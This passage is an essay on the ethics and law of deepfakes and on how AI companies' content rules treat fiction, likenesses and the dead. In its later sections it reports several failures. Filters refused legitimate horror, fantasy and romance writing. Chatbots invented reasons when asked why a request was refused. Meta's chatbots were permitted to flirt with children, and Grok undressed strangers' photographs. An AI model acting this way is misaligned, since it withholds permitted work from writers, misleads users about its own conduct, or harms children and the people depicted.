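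Öhman admitted that he had no data on what most people think, but Brigham, Wei and colleagues have since collected some in *Violation of my body* (2024). They asked 315 Americans to imagine that somebody had used AI to make a video of them and that they did not know it existed. The maker was either a stranger or an intimate partner, and the purpose was harm, entertainment or sexual pleasure. Respondents minded sexual videos least when a partner made them for sexual pleasure, but 82% still called this unacceptable. About three quarters of those who judged a sexual video made by a partner thought it totally acceptable for a couple to make real intimate images consensually, so most of them weren't simply prudish.

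The survey did not rule out a leak, so these respondents were not judging Öhman's case, in which the video can never leak. One respondent thought the video was fine as long as nobody shared it. Another made Öhman's comparison unprompted, saying there was no way to stop a stranger from fantasising, or from writing the fantasy down or drawing it. But some objected that their bodies belonged to them, and that objection applies even if the video stays secret.

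### Authority over one's own image

Kirkpatrick thinks that a man who makes a deepfake of a woman overrides her authority to decide what others may do with her image. He starts from wrongs that leave no damage. Someone who promises not to photograph a friend and then secretly does so wrongs the friend, even if nobody ever finds out, and a trespasser who leaves no trace still wrongs the landowner. To explain why these acts and the deepfake are wrong, Kirkpatrick draws on the philosopher David Owens, who holds that people have an interest in controlling what others are permitted to do to them and their property, apart from any benefit the control brings.

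Kirkpatrick tests the idea on an unusual case. After a pornographic actor performs and releases a scene, somebody films a body double repeating it exactly, then puts the actor's face on the double. The fake shows only what the actor really did and the public has already seen, but Kirkpatrick thinks it still wrongs the actor. He compares its maker to a creditor who steals a chequebook and forges a cheque for the exact sum he is owed. The amount is right, but only the debtor was entitled to sign. The comparison also explains why labelling the video as fake doesn't remove the wrong, since admitting to a forgery doesn't give the forger the right to sign.

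*The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (de Ruiter, 2021), an earlier account, ties the wrong to identity. People recognise a woman by her face and voice, and she expresses herself through both, so she finds it hard to disown a realistic video in which her own face moves and reacts. One woman who discovered such a video of herself described desperately wanting to say it wasn't her. De Ruiter concludes that people have a right to digital self-representation, which forbids hyper-realistic footage that shows them in ways they would object to but does not let them control everything others post about them.

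This theory explains well what is wrong with a video that people see, even if the only other person who sees it is the woman herself. It may not cover a video that only the maker ever sees, because her identity in other people's eyes has not changed and she has nothing to disown. Kirkpatrick makes this objection to such theories. Story and Jenkins, two philosophers he discusses, accept the consequence and doubt that a person who keeps such a video strictly to himself does anything inherently wrong.

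Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, relies on the principle that making a sexual image of someone requires separate consent. People who agree to have sex have not thereby agreed to be filmed, which is why filming guests with a hidden camera in a rented flat wrongs them. Benn argues that a deepfake can be an image *of* someone in the same two ways as a photograph, because it looks like her and derives from photographs of her. Likeness alone isn't enough, since an ant that happened to trace Churchill's face in the sand would not have made a picture of him.

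A critic could reply that someone who hides a camera learns something about the guests, whereas the deepfake maker learns nothing about the woman. The body in the video is a guess, just as it was when he imagined her. Benn accepts that the maker has not intruded on her private life and bases the argument on consent. The argument therefore persuades only people who already think that using a person's picture for sex requires her permission, while merely thinking about her does not. It doesn't explain that difference, which a solution to the dilemma has to do.

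### A drawing, a story and a lifelike video

Suppose three men have the same sexual fantasy about the same famous actress. One draws it in pencil, one writes it as a story, and one has an AI model turn it into a realistic video. None of them shows the result to anybody. The four accounts seem to judge these cases as follows.

| | Pencil drawing | Written story | Lifelike video |
|---|---|---|---|
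| Öhman | Acceptable, unless such drawings become a common means of oppressing women | Presumably the same | Acceptable in isolation, wrong as part of a wider practice |
| de Ruiter | Outside her right, because it is not hyper-realistic footage | Outside it | Within it, though the reason for the right is weaker if nobody else sees the video |
| Kirkpatrick | Acceptable, because the artist interprets the actress | Presumably the same | Wrong |
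| Benn | Probably wrong without her consent | Probably outside the argument, which concerns images | Wrong without her consent |

Kirkpatrick distinguishes depicting someone from simulating her. A drawing of an actress is only about her, because the artist works through his own perception and skill, whereas a model processes data from her face and makes her seem to perform.

But the first man might paint so well that nobody could tell his picture from a frame of the video. Kirkpatrick's view would then imply that the frame wrongs the actress and the painting does not, and she is unlikely to agree. His examples of innocent pictures include a portrait of a celebrity, a cartoon of a politician and a photograph shown to a hairdresser, but none of them is sexual, so they don't test this case. He also condemns the video because its maker treats the actress as material for his own gratification,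 but the painter seems to do the same.

One could accept this and say that the painting wrongs her too. But then it is hard to excuse the pencil sketch or the story, and the theory comes much closer again to condemning fantasies. American law, at least, allows the story. In the "cannibal cop" case, discussed in Jotwell, a New York police officer had written online about kidnapping and eating women he knew. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that his fantasies did not amount to a criminal conspiracy.

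Perhaps the difference is one of degree. All three men use the actress sexually without asking her, but a story uses little more than her name, while a lifelike video uses her face, voice and movements. On that view, the story and the sketch might be slightly disrespectful and the video a real wrong, and only the video could be serious enough to involve the police.

Outside Öhman's example, there is a simpler argument for the British law, which is that no technology guarantees a file will stay private. Phones get stolen, couples separate and accounts get hacked, and a convincing sexual video can do great damage once it leaks. The state punishes drunk drivers even when they get home safely, because they put other people at risk, and it could punish the maker of a realistic deepfake for the same reason. This argument doesn't depend on the idea that an act can be wrong without harming anyone,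 but it would be stronger if somebody had measured how often such files leak.

### Outrage or injury?

Most deepfake statutes reach further than defamation and privacy law because a caption admitting that the depiction is fake is not a defense. In *A Real Account of Deep Fakes*, Sobel (2026) concludes that these statutes ban certain depictions because they are outrageous, regardless of what they assert, if anything, and that legislators have obscured this by writing about forgeries and falsehoods.

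The argument depends on a difference between recording and depicting. A photograph records an event, while a deepfake shows what an event would look like, as a drawing does. A reason for restricting records may therefore not apply to deepfakes. Sobel complains that courts have dodged this question in challenges to similar laws, such as bans on "morphed" abuse images, which are made by editing an innocent photograph of a real child. The courts treat these images as if they recorded something that happened.

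A deepfake of a real woman starts from photographs of her, as Benn would point out, but it records nothing about the scene it shows.

If Sobel is right, the laws are vulnerable, because American courts distrust bans on expression that people find outrageous. The Supreme Court rejected outrageousness as a standard in the Falwell case. A year later, in *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), it held that a state could not use the offense people took as grounds for punishing a protester who burned the American flag. A state defending a deepfake law on Sobel's terms would probably have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Sobel thinks the bans are justified, since sexual deepfakes do harm whether or not they deceive, but wants courts to confront the problem openly.

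A defender of deepfake laws can reply that they protect the interests of the woman in the picture, since they don't apply if she agreed to it. A law against outrageous pictures as such would apply even if she had agreed, just as obscenity law applies even when the performers consented. A man who burns his own flag may enrage people, but he takes nothing from them. Deepfake laws are more like a rule against burning a neighbour's flag, which wrongs the neighbour whether or not it offends anyone's patriotism.

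Feldman (2026), in *Grok's digital fakes of real people are criminal assault*, uses a similar idea to defend a much wider ban, which would prohibit using anyone's photograph to make a fake image meant to depict that person. Feldman thinks the ban would be consistent with the First Amendment because the common law has long given people some control over their likeness. Taken literally, however, it would cover a lot of satire.

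Whether a private deepfake counts as a harm in Feinberg's sense depends on whether it sets back a genuine interest. For Feinberg, an interest is a stake in something, not just a passing wish, and most people have a stake in who uses their bodies and images sexually. He also held that a person can be harmed without knowing it, for example by gossips who ruin her good name in a distant town. By the same reasoning, a man who has a private sexual deepfake of a woman sets back her interest in deciding who may use her image sexually and violates her right to decide. That would be a harm, though usually a smaller one than losing a job.

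This reply may turn every wrong into a harm. If overriding someone's control is enough to harm them, a trespasser who leaves no trace has harmed the landowner. Kirkpatrick instead treats the private deepfake as a wrong without a harm, which on a strict harm principle would leave the state no reason to punish it. A defender of the laws has to say that some kinds of control matter much more than others. Few landowners have anything at stake when a trespass leaves no trace, but people organise their closest relationships around deciding who may see and touch them sexually.

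Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, denies that everyone can make this distinction, arguing that people who accept online sex work cannot consistently think pornographic deepfakes are worse than other deepfakes. Such people can't object that sexual images are shameful, but they can approve of sex and still mind a stranger's sexual touch far more than a stranger's elbow on the bus. Consent can be especially important in sex without sex being disreputable, and a sex worker may insist on that more firmly than anyone.

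### Labelled fakes

People object to some deepfakes even when a label makes clear that they are fictional, which suggests that deception is not the whole problem. In *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) studied a representative sample of American adults, who thought non-consensual pornographic deepfakes were extremely harmful and no less wrong when labelled as fictional. Participants judged other deepfakes substantially less wrong if they carried a label, or if they showed nothing as damaging as illegal drug use. In a follow-up study, people considered making and spreading a sexual deepfake as harmful as spreading real intimate images without consent, and slightly more blameworthy.

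These results fit Kirkpatrick's account better than any theory based on lying. They also fit ordinary moral disgust, because a labelled video is just as pornographic. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking about a labelled deepfake whose subject had agreed to it. Disgusted respondents would presumably still object, while those objecting on the subject's behalf would not. Brigham and colleagues' findings hint at concern for the subject, since lack of consent was the most common reason respondents gave for rejecting a fake, and only a few called the videos gross or creepy.

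People may be too lenient about labelled fakes that aren't sexual. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some of the Americans watched a fake Nancy Pelosi sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. Viewers found the fakes much less believable than genuine speeches, but thought less of the politicians anyway. Fact-checks made the videos even less believable but did not improve the politicians' reputations.

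The damage had largely faded by the end of the week, and a correction afterwards is not quite the same as a label on the video. Still, the experiment suggests that a fake can set back somebody's interests even if viewers suspect that she never did what it shows. That supports Sobel's claim that falsity isn't what matters. The experiment may even be relevant to the man who keeps his video to himself. He knows it is fake because he made it, but it could still affect what he thinks of the woman, which may matter a good deal to her if they work together.

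### Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora

At the end of September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a video model with a social app. Users could upload their own likeness and make AI videos with it, as The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?* explains. Living people had to agree before other users could use their likenesses, but OpenAI allowed videos of historical figures, and videos of dead celebrities soon filled the app. One showed Martin Luther King Jr. making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech, and another showed him wrestling Malcolm X.

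Zelda Williams, daughter of the comedian Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her AI videos of him and said he would not have wanted them. Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter Bernice also asked people to stop.

In mid-October, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused videos of King because some users had made disrespectful ones. OpenAI said there were strong free-speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness. Representatives of a dead person could ask the company to block that person's likeness. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing the app, which left less than six months to judge how well the policy worked.

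OpenAI's block on videos of King would apply even if the user were a consenting adult, nobody else saw the video and no harmful act followed, but it would not apply to a video of an invented preacher. OpenAI was therefore protecting either King or his family, and the family's grounds for complaint are easier to see.

### Can anyone harm the dead?

Perhaps the relatives were offended and nobody else was affected. Feinberg took this kind of offense seriously because it is personal, like that of the widow whose husband's face researchers destroyed. People also sent Williams the videos against her wishes. That is a reason for them to stop, but OpenAI's policy went much further.

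Offense to relatives also can't explain why anyone should respect dead people who left no family. A museum in Florida used a deepfake of Salvador Dalí to greet its visitors. According to de Ruiter, Dalí had no surviving relatives and had left his estate to Spain, so the Dalí Foundation there gave permission. If only relatives' feelings counted, the museum could have used the deepfake without permission.

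Relatives and estates can also treat the dead badly. In 2018 King's estate licensed one of his sermons for a Super Bowl commercial for Ram trucks. Elsewhere in that sermon, King warned his congregation about advertisers who persuade people to spend too much on cars. The estate had the legal right to license the recording, but the commercial may still have been unfair to King.

In *Harm to Others* (1984), the first of his four volumes, Feinberg argues that some interests survive death. People want their reputations, their children and the causes they work for to actually do well, not just to believe that they are doing well. Suppose a woman spends thirty years building a school. It collapses a year before she dies, and her friends keep the news from her. Most people would agree that this is bad for her. If the school instead collapses a year after her death, her experiences are the same, so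 it is hard to see why this should be any less bad for her.

Anyone who thinks a private deepfake harms a woman who never finds out has already accepted half of this argument, since the harm can't consist in anything she feels. The remaining difference is that King no longer exists. The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus thought this was decisive, because once we are dead there is nobody left to harm.

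Feinberg, following the philosopher George Pitcher, answers that the harm belongs to the person who was once alive, and that a later event can harm that person without changing the past. A soldier's letter becomes his last because he dies the next day, although the letter itself doesn't change. Similarly, if the school fails after its founder's death, it turns out that she had spent thirty years on something that was going to fail.

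This may well be right, but it is a strange basis for a criminal law. It implies that an app released in 2025 made King worse off in 1963, even though it changed nothing that happened in his life. Ernest Partridge, an early critic of Feinberg, thought that the dead have no interests and that we respect their wishes for the sake of the living, who want to be able to count on the same respect after they die. That explains wills quite well, and it would also give everyone now alive a reason to want limits on what companies do with the dead.

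Feinberg and Partridge would both ask what the dead person wanted. Robin Williams's wishes are unusually clear. De Ruiter reports that Williams's will prohibited the commercial use of his voice and image until 25 years after his death. The clause could hardly bind everyone who used Sora, but it is good evidence that he cared, while alive, about how his voice and image would be used after his death. King left no instruction about AI, but he had put a great deal of himself into that speech. A video that turns it into a racist joke works against what he was trying to achieve, unlike a video of him playing basketball.

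The objection still applies when a simulation of a dead person uses only that person's own words. In 2021 a documentary about the chef Anthony Bourdain used an AI imitation of his voice to read words he had written. His ex-wife publicly denied saying he would have been happy with it. The case resembles Kirkpatrick's forged cheque because the content was accurate but Bourdain had not authorised the performance.

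De Ruiter proposes that the next of kin decide on behalf of the dead, since they usually know best what the person would have wanted, even if they sometimes disagree over money. Benn's argument suggests a limit on their power. A relative may consent to surgery for an unconscious patient, but not to sex or pornography on the patient's behalf. If the same is true after death, no heir can authorise a sexual deepfake of someone who did not authorise it while alive.

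Treating a likeness as property makes it easier to ignore that limit. *Deepfakes are testing the limits of IP law* (Mak, 2026) reports that members of Congress reintroduced the NO FAKES Act in May 2026. The Act would essentially give every American an intellectual property right in their own voice and likeness. But people can license their property, sometimes without reading the contract. Rothman, quoted in The Pennsylvania Gazette, warned that under an earlier draft a person's replica might appear in pornography she didn't know anyone had authorised.

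Giving estates control can also restrict free speech. The makers of the 2014 film *Selma* had to write imitations of King's speeches because his estate, which held the copyright, had licensed the film rights to someone else. If the estate had also had a veto over King's likeness, it might have been able to stop the film altogether. An estate could use the same veto to block a critical biography as easily as a cruel joke.

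The case for a criminal ban on videos like Sora's is therefore weak. It is disputed whether the dead have interests at all, any they do have presumably fade over time, and historians and satirists have strong claims to be allowed to depict them. A company needs much less reason to refuse a video than a state needs to ban it. On the day Sora launched, OpenAI could have refused to generate the video of King making monkey noises without first settling whether he still had interests to harm.

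## What AI companies' rules forbid in fiction, and the reasons they give

OpenAI opened its image generator DALL·E 2 to outside testers in April 2022. Its content policy banned images that were "not G-rated" (G is the American film rating for all ages). One banned category, "shocking", covered bodily fluids, obscene gestures and other subjects that might "shock or disgust". OpenAI was openly trying to prevent offense, and the policy applied even if the people in the image were invented and only the person who had asked for it saw it.

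Under Feinberg's test, the user's consent would settle that case. The policy makes more sense as protection against surprises. Early image generators often produced things that nobody had requested, and a person who wants a picture of a hospital may not want a realistic wound in it. But OpenAI could have prevented such surprises by forbidding only the gore that users hadn't asked for. It probably forbade requested gore too because it expected people to post the images, and each image carried a row of coloured squares identifying the program that made it.

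### From the cinema to the office

OpenAI made its next big change in February 2023, when it merged its content rules into a single policy for all uses, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). In May 2024 it published the first Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* quotes a rule against content that is inappropriate "in a professional setting". Such content might include erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity.

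This replaced the standard of children's cinema with that of the office, but the new standard was still based on offense. Offices have such norms because colleagues can't easily get away from one another, which is Simpson's point about captured attention. That reason doesn't apply to a novelist working alone at home. The list allowed for this only in the case of profanity, which it qualified with the word "unsolicited".

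In February 2025 OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec around users' intellectual freedom, with real harm as the limit (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*). The October 2025 version (*Model Spec*, 2025) sorts content into three levels. The model must never produce sexual content involving minors. It must not give out hazardous information, such as instructions for making weapons, though it may sometimes translate or summarise what a user supplies. Erotica and gore are merely "sensitive", so the model may produce them in suitable contexts, which can include creative work. OpenAI's summary of its August 2026 changes (*Model Release Notes*, 2026) mentions teenagers and false premises but not adult fiction.

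Offense is still part of this scheme, since "sensitive" describes how people react to content rather than any harm it does them. But the rule now depends on where the content appears and what it is for, which is much closer to Feinberg's test than a film rating is.

Other image services kept plainer rules against offense for longer. In late 2024, Gao, Chen and colleagues collected the policies of 14 AI tools for *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025). Midjourney told users not to make images that were "inherently disrespectful", and DreamStudio blurred anything that people might consider "inappropriate or offensive".

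### What the companies now say about fiction

OpenAI's usage policy, in force since 20 November 2026, binds its customers. Outside its rules on minors, it doesn't mention fiction, erotica or gore. It forbids using OpenAI's services for "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content", in a list that also includes terrorism, weapons and gambling. Most items on the list are real-world activities, so writing a rape scene for a novel probably doesn't count as using the service for sexual violence, but a cautious author couldn't be sure. The list also includes harassment and hate-based violence, but the policy gives no guidance on how to write a racist character.

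Such a policy covers what users may do. Developers set separate rules for how the model responds, which Klyman (2024) notes in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* are generally broader. For instance, many developers train their models to be polite without forbidding users to generate rude content. A refusal therefore does not show that the user has violated the policy.

Google is the most open about treating offense as a reason for restrictions. Its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* give the aim as avoiding outputs that could cause "real-world harm or offense". Gemini should not depict gratuitous violence, "whether real or fictional", and should not produce erotic content or depictions of rape. Google adds that context matters and that it considers artistic uses. A depiction is therefore not exempt just because it is fictional, though an artistic purpose may exempt it. Somebody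 also has to decide whether a particular killing is gratuitous, which critics have disagreed about in films for decades.

Google also bars statements that dehumanise people or call for discrimination against a protected group. A slave-owner in a historical novel has to say such things to be believable. Google does not mention villains, so a novelist who writes one must rely on its general allowance for art.

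Anthropic makes the Claude models. The version of its usage policy that took effect in September 2025 forbids sexually explicit content, and its ban on sexualising minors covers fictional settings and role-play. The policy also lists graphic violence and gratuitous gore under psychologically or emotionally harmful content. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, a long statement of how Claude should behave and why, leaves much more to judgment. Generating child sexual abuse material is one of the few things it rules out absolutely. When asked for a realistic portrayal of a crime, Claude should weigh the value of the creative work against the chance that the information could help someone do harm, so whether a fictional murderer's method would work matters more than how cruel he is.

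xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, in a version that the company has since replaced, left customers free to use its service as they liked if they were "a good human", obeyed the law and did not harm people. It also barred pornographic depictions of real people. That rule did not prevent the Grok scandal, and since most of Grok's pictures showed people in underwear or swimwear, it would have missed many of them even if xAI had enforced it. In January 2026 Musk wrote that Grok's adult setting was supposed to allow some nudity of imaginary adults, though not real ones, to the standard of an R-rated film.

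Companies that publish their models' weights, so that anyone can download and run them, have often been more permissive about sexual content. When Klyman compared policies in April 2024, Meta and the French developer Mistral prohibited only sexual content related to prostitution or sexual violence, while DeepSeek and some others banned sexual content more broadly. Stability AI, which releases the image generator Stable Diffusion, broadened its policy in July 2025 to prohibit sexually explicit content in general.

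OpenAI applies two different tests to depictions of real people. Its usage policy prohibits deception: it forbids using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". But OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* forbids editing a picture of any real individual without explicit consent, even if the result would fool no one. The same document lets users generate images of many public figures from a written description unless they have opted out. A politician therefore has less protection against a picture generated from her name than against an edited photograph. This difference is hard to justify if the two pictures look equally real, though the looser rule for generated pictures leaves more room for satire.

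### Meta's leaked guidelines

The people who train and test models need more detail than the short published policies give. In August 2025 Reuters obtained more than 200 pages of Meta's internal standards for its chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, and the company confirmed that the document was genuine.

The company didn't expect the public to read these standards. They allowed the chatbot to show adults being punched or kicked, but not gore or death. An exception to the ban on hate speech allowed it to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. If a user asked for a topless picture of the singer Taylor Swift covering herself with her hands, the standards suggested showing her holding an enormous fish instead.

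The passage that caused the outcry allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed it after Reuters asked about it. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", but said Meta had not revised some other passages Reuters had pointed out. In October 2025 Meta announced that its AI's responses to teenagers would follow the PG-13 film rating.

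In this case a real child was talking to an invented character. All the companies described above forbid sexual content about invented children, who have no interests that anyone could set back, yet Meta's written rules allowed its product to flirt with real children. A liberal would have considered the flirting more urgent to forbid, because a seductive chatbot can harm the child who is talking to it, and showing this requires no argument about what viewers might do later.

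### Matching the reasons to the rules

The four questions help show whether a company's stated reason explains everything its rule covers. The table's third column shows when the rule would stop applying.

| Rule | Stated reason | It stops applying if | Reason that best explains its scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022: only G-rated images | Avoiding harm and shock | None of the four | Offense, and OpenAI's reputation |
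| OpenAI: no sexual content involving minors, even in fiction | Children deserve special protection | None of the four | Morality and legal exposure |
| OpenAI: no unauthorised likeness that could pass as authentic | Privacy | No real person is depicted | Harm to the person depicted |
| Google: no gratuitous violence, even in fiction | Avoiding real-world harm or offense | None of the four | Distaste, and Google's reputation |
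| Anthropic: no graphic violence or gratuitous gore | Psychological or emotional harm | None of the four | Hard paternalism or distaste |
| xAI, older policy: no pornographic likenesses | Not harming people | No real person is depicted | Harm to the person depicted |
| Meta, after its correction: no romantic conversations with children | Consistency with its other policies | The user is an adult | Protecting the child who is using it |

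The rules on likenesses match their stated reasons best. Each company gives a reason that concerns real people, and its rule applies only to depictions of real people.

The rules on violence fit their reasons less well. If a man asks Gemini for the video of the invented victim's beating, the only people offended are those who disapprove of what he watches, and research on violent games offers little support for a claim of real-world harm. Anthropic's heading suggests that gore damages the user. It might damage a person who stumbles on it, but millions of adults read horror for pleasure and seem unharmed. A company could say instead that it doesn't want its product to write torture scenes for their own sake, which would be a respectable reason for not taking part.

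### The absolute rule about children

OpenAI's ban on sexual content involving minors is the strictest content rule in the Model Spec. The model may not translate or summarise such material, even when the user supplies it. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user requests a story about a schoolchild and a teacher. The model should decline, and may offer a story without sexual detail that explores the psychological and legal consequences. It may also discuss abuse in educational settings and in people's accounts of what happened to them, if it stays factual and non-graphic.

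OpenAI says that children deserve special protection. This explains the rules against grooming and against pictures of real children, but the pupil in the story is fictional and cannot be protected. OpenAI could argue that such stories lead to abuse, though most of the evidence concerns photographs, and even that evidence is weak. It could also cite the law. Canada has prosecuted a horror novelist over one scene, and American obscenity law can apply to text. A company that serves many countries has good reason to keep well within all these laws.

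The rule looks like the moral refusal most people would give a stranger who asked for such a story, backed by a strong legal incentive.

The rule also limits the help a model can give with serious fiction. Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita* and Toni Morrison's *The Bluest Eye* both deal with the sexual abuse of a girl, and neither keeps to a factual tone. A model under this rule can discuss those books but may be unable to help someone draft a comparable scene. The rule could also affect translators. The loss is probably small, since writers can still compose those passages without help. An exception for serious literature would require the model to judge the seriousness of every stranger who claimed it.

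Besides refusing requests for abusive stories about minors, OpenAI says in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) that it bans people who try to get its models to write them, and reports those people to the national clearinghouse when apparent CSAM is involved. In November 2026 it added a milder step, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. When someone tries to find abusive material, ChatGPT shows a warning and points the person towards help. ChatGPT also deletes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI took advice from Ó Ciardha and from the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse.

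The warning fits the harm principle better than the ban on stories does, because it is meant for people who may go on to hurt somebody and gives them a chance to stop before anyone calls the police.

### Many prohibitions, few explanations

Klyman gathered the policies of 30 developers and recorded which of 127 prohibitions each policy contained. Anthropic's had the most, with 69, while OpenAI's had 46 and that of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had six. These totals measure how detailed a policy is rather than how strict, since a single sentence forbidding all harmful content would count once.

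Of the 30 developers, 26 explicitly prohibited misinformation, but only 21 named harm to children or child sexual abuse material. The other nine did not think it necessary to name such material, but they still banned it, because all 30 prohibited illegal content. Klyman suggests that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm or legal liability.

Klyman also draws a comparison with 3D printers, which some public libraries forbid people to use for printing untraceable guns, sex toys and swastikas. A gun can kill someone, a sex toy harms nobody, and a swastika mostly matters if other people see it. AI companies' policies combine different reasons for their bans, much as these library rules do.

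Gao and colleagues found that the 14 policies they studied did not clearly explain why the companies moderate content, beyond general statements about safety and responsible development. Social media companies, whose policies are older, tend to give reasons. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), writing for a free-speech think tank at Vanderbilt University, similarly found that most AI companies worded their rules on hate speech and disinformation vaguely and did not tie them to explicitly defined aims.

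Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also gave eight models 64 lawful but controversial requests each, 512 in all. The models rarely refused outright, and did so less often than in a similar exercise in 2024. They wrote abstract arguments more readily than social media posts, perhaps because a post is closer to being used on somebody. In an overall ranking that also covered policies and transparency, Grok 4 came first with 65.2% and a model from the Chinese company Alibaba came last with 21.9%.

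The requests were about politics and human rights, so we can infer little from the results about horror or romance. The ranking also measures only whether a model will discuss contentious subjects, not whether it will use a person's photograph against her. Grok came first in October 2025, but by January it was editing photographs of strangers to undress them.

### What fiction writers complain about

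For a second study, Gao and colleagues searched Reddit for discussions of moderation by people using AI tools for creative work. They found 1,123 relevant posts and analysed a random sample of 130, with 3,839 comments. Users reported that all six tools in the study blocked plainly malicious requests, and some were grateful, including one who was glad that deepfake tools hadn't existed in their teens.

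But users of all six complained that the systems didn't account for the purpose of creative work. Filters treated horror and fantasy as violence, and romance as sexual content. One person couldn't ask for a "headshot" of a character, apparently because the word can also mean a gunshot to the head. Others said the tools blocked scenes that were acceptable on network television or in books for young teenagers. Writers who wanted something darker also found the stories bland and cheerful. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to how developers train models rather than to content rules.

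The study shows what can go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often. The researchers searched for words like "censor", "ban" and "refuse", and people seldom post on Reddit when a chatbot writes the battle scene they asked for. The posts also date from October 2024 or earlier, before OpenAI relaxed its approach.

Problems often arose over explanations. When users asked why the tool had refused a request, the chatbot gave a made-up reason because it had no information about why the filter had blocked it. Only five of the 14 policies clearly described an appeals process, and most appeals concerned suspended accounts, not blocked requests. One user waited five months to get an account back. Another stopped trying ideas for fear of triggering warnings, and then stopped using the tool.

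Mill's distinction between avoiding a person and punishing him applies to account suspensions. When a novelist turns down a commission for a torture scene, the customer can still ask her for a love story. If an AI company suspends his account for the same request, he can't use the service for the love story or anything else. That is closer to a punishment, so the company ought to have a better reason for it than distaste, and ought at least to tell him which rule he broke.

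### The Archive of Our Own

Some publishers of fiction make very different choices. The Archive of Our Own is a website for fan fiction, which is mostly stories about characters from other people's books, films and games. A nonprofit, the Organization for Transformative Works, has run it since 2009 on donations and volunteer labour. In the site's terms, the nonprofit promises not to remove work for being offensive, "no matter how awful, repugnant, or badly spelled" its staff find it.

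The archive labels upsetting stories instead of banning them. Authors must warn readers of graphic violence, rape or underage sex, or state that they have chosen not to give warnings, which also tells readers that the story may contain such material. Feinberg would approve, because a reader who opens a labelled story has accepted the risk of offense. The archive does exclude photographic or photorealistic sexual images of children, because it treats pictures that might record real abuse differently from stories, which can't.

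The archive also hosts fiction about real people, such as singers and actors, some of it sexual. Under its terms, writing such a story is never harassment in itself, even if the person is harmed or dies in it. But deliberately showing the story to its subject, for example by dedicating it to her as a gift, may be harassment. The wrong is making her an unwilling reader, so the rule would stop applying at the second of the four questions.

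This works fairly well for text. Readers of a fan fiction site know that the stories are invented, and the stories use little of the singer beyond her name and public persona. It would work badly for lifelike video, which can reach people who have never heard of the site and harm her even if nobody sends it to her. Even with text, a singer who searches for her own name may find stories she wishes she hadn't. The archive in effect treats her ability to avoid reading them as enough protection.

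The archive can keep such rules partly because of how it began. In 2007 the blogging site LiveJournal suspended hundreds of journals after campaigners complained about sexual material involving minors. The suspended journals included fan fiction and a discussion group for readers of *Lolita*, and LiveJournal restored many of the journals after an outcry. Fans who were already planning their own archive took the suspensions as proof that they needed to own the servers. The archive carries no advertising and sells nothing, so advertisers can't threaten to leave. It also publishes stories that people wrote themselves, whereas an AI company's product writes the story.

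### Law, payments and reputation

That last difference affects a company's legal liability. American law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, but courts have not settled whether this protection covers text that a company's own model generates. The Chinese courts treated the makers of Alien Chat as the producers of its obscene conversations. More than 40 of the 127 prohibitions in Klyman's survey concern content that may be illegal, and Klyman thinks developers included them partly to reduce their liability.

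Obeying the law is a sound reason for a company to restrict fiction, but it doesn't explain why anyone should want the restriction. If a developer refuses to generate obscene stories because obscenity law forbids them, and that law rests on morality, then the developer's restriction also rests on morality.

Companies also depend on other companies' platforms and payment systems, which have their own content rules. Apple's App Store rules exclude content that is offensive, "in exceptionally poor taste, or just plain creepy". Adobe's *Content Requirements* for plug-ins forbid nudity, gore and strong language for the sake of "user safety and acceptable standards". In 2025 the game store Steam removed some adult games to satisfy its payment processors. According to Valve, which owns Steam, the processors had cited a Mastercard rule against selling anything "patently offensive" that lacks serious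 artistic value.

Those words are close to two parts of the Miller test. But Mastercard's rule, unlike that test in an obscenity trial, can be applied without a jury or a defense lawyer, and to material that isn't sexual. Mastercard replied that it allows all lawful purchases, and it never dealt with Valve directly, so each firm in the chain could say that another had made the decision.

Writers who use an app built on another company's model may have nobody to argue with about the rules. Scene One, a novel-writing app, says in its *Content Filter Policy for AI Writing Assistant* that it would itself allow almost any story, except writing that actively harms real individuals. But its AI supplier forbids anything overly sexual or violent and could cut off the app's access. Scene One can't say exactly where the line is, and expects romance and erotica writers to run into it most often. Klyman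 describes a similar pressure on cloud services that offer models from several developers. A service that wanted one policy for all of them would have to adopt the strictest rule in every category.

Mill's worry about having nowhere else to go is therefore reasonable, but writers still have alternatives. They can download an open model and run it at home, and Gao and colleagues found that one service, NovelAI, moderates almost nothing. These alternatives require money or technical skill, and payment processors have power over many of them too.

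Companies are fairly open about wanting to protect themselves. The Model Spec lists avoiding legal and reputational harm among OpenAI's aims, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the goal as keeping its "license to operate". A company that refuses a gory story for this reason is responding to the profound offense it expects others to feel. Its managers may not mind the story, but they know that a journalist might publish it and that many readers would be appalled.

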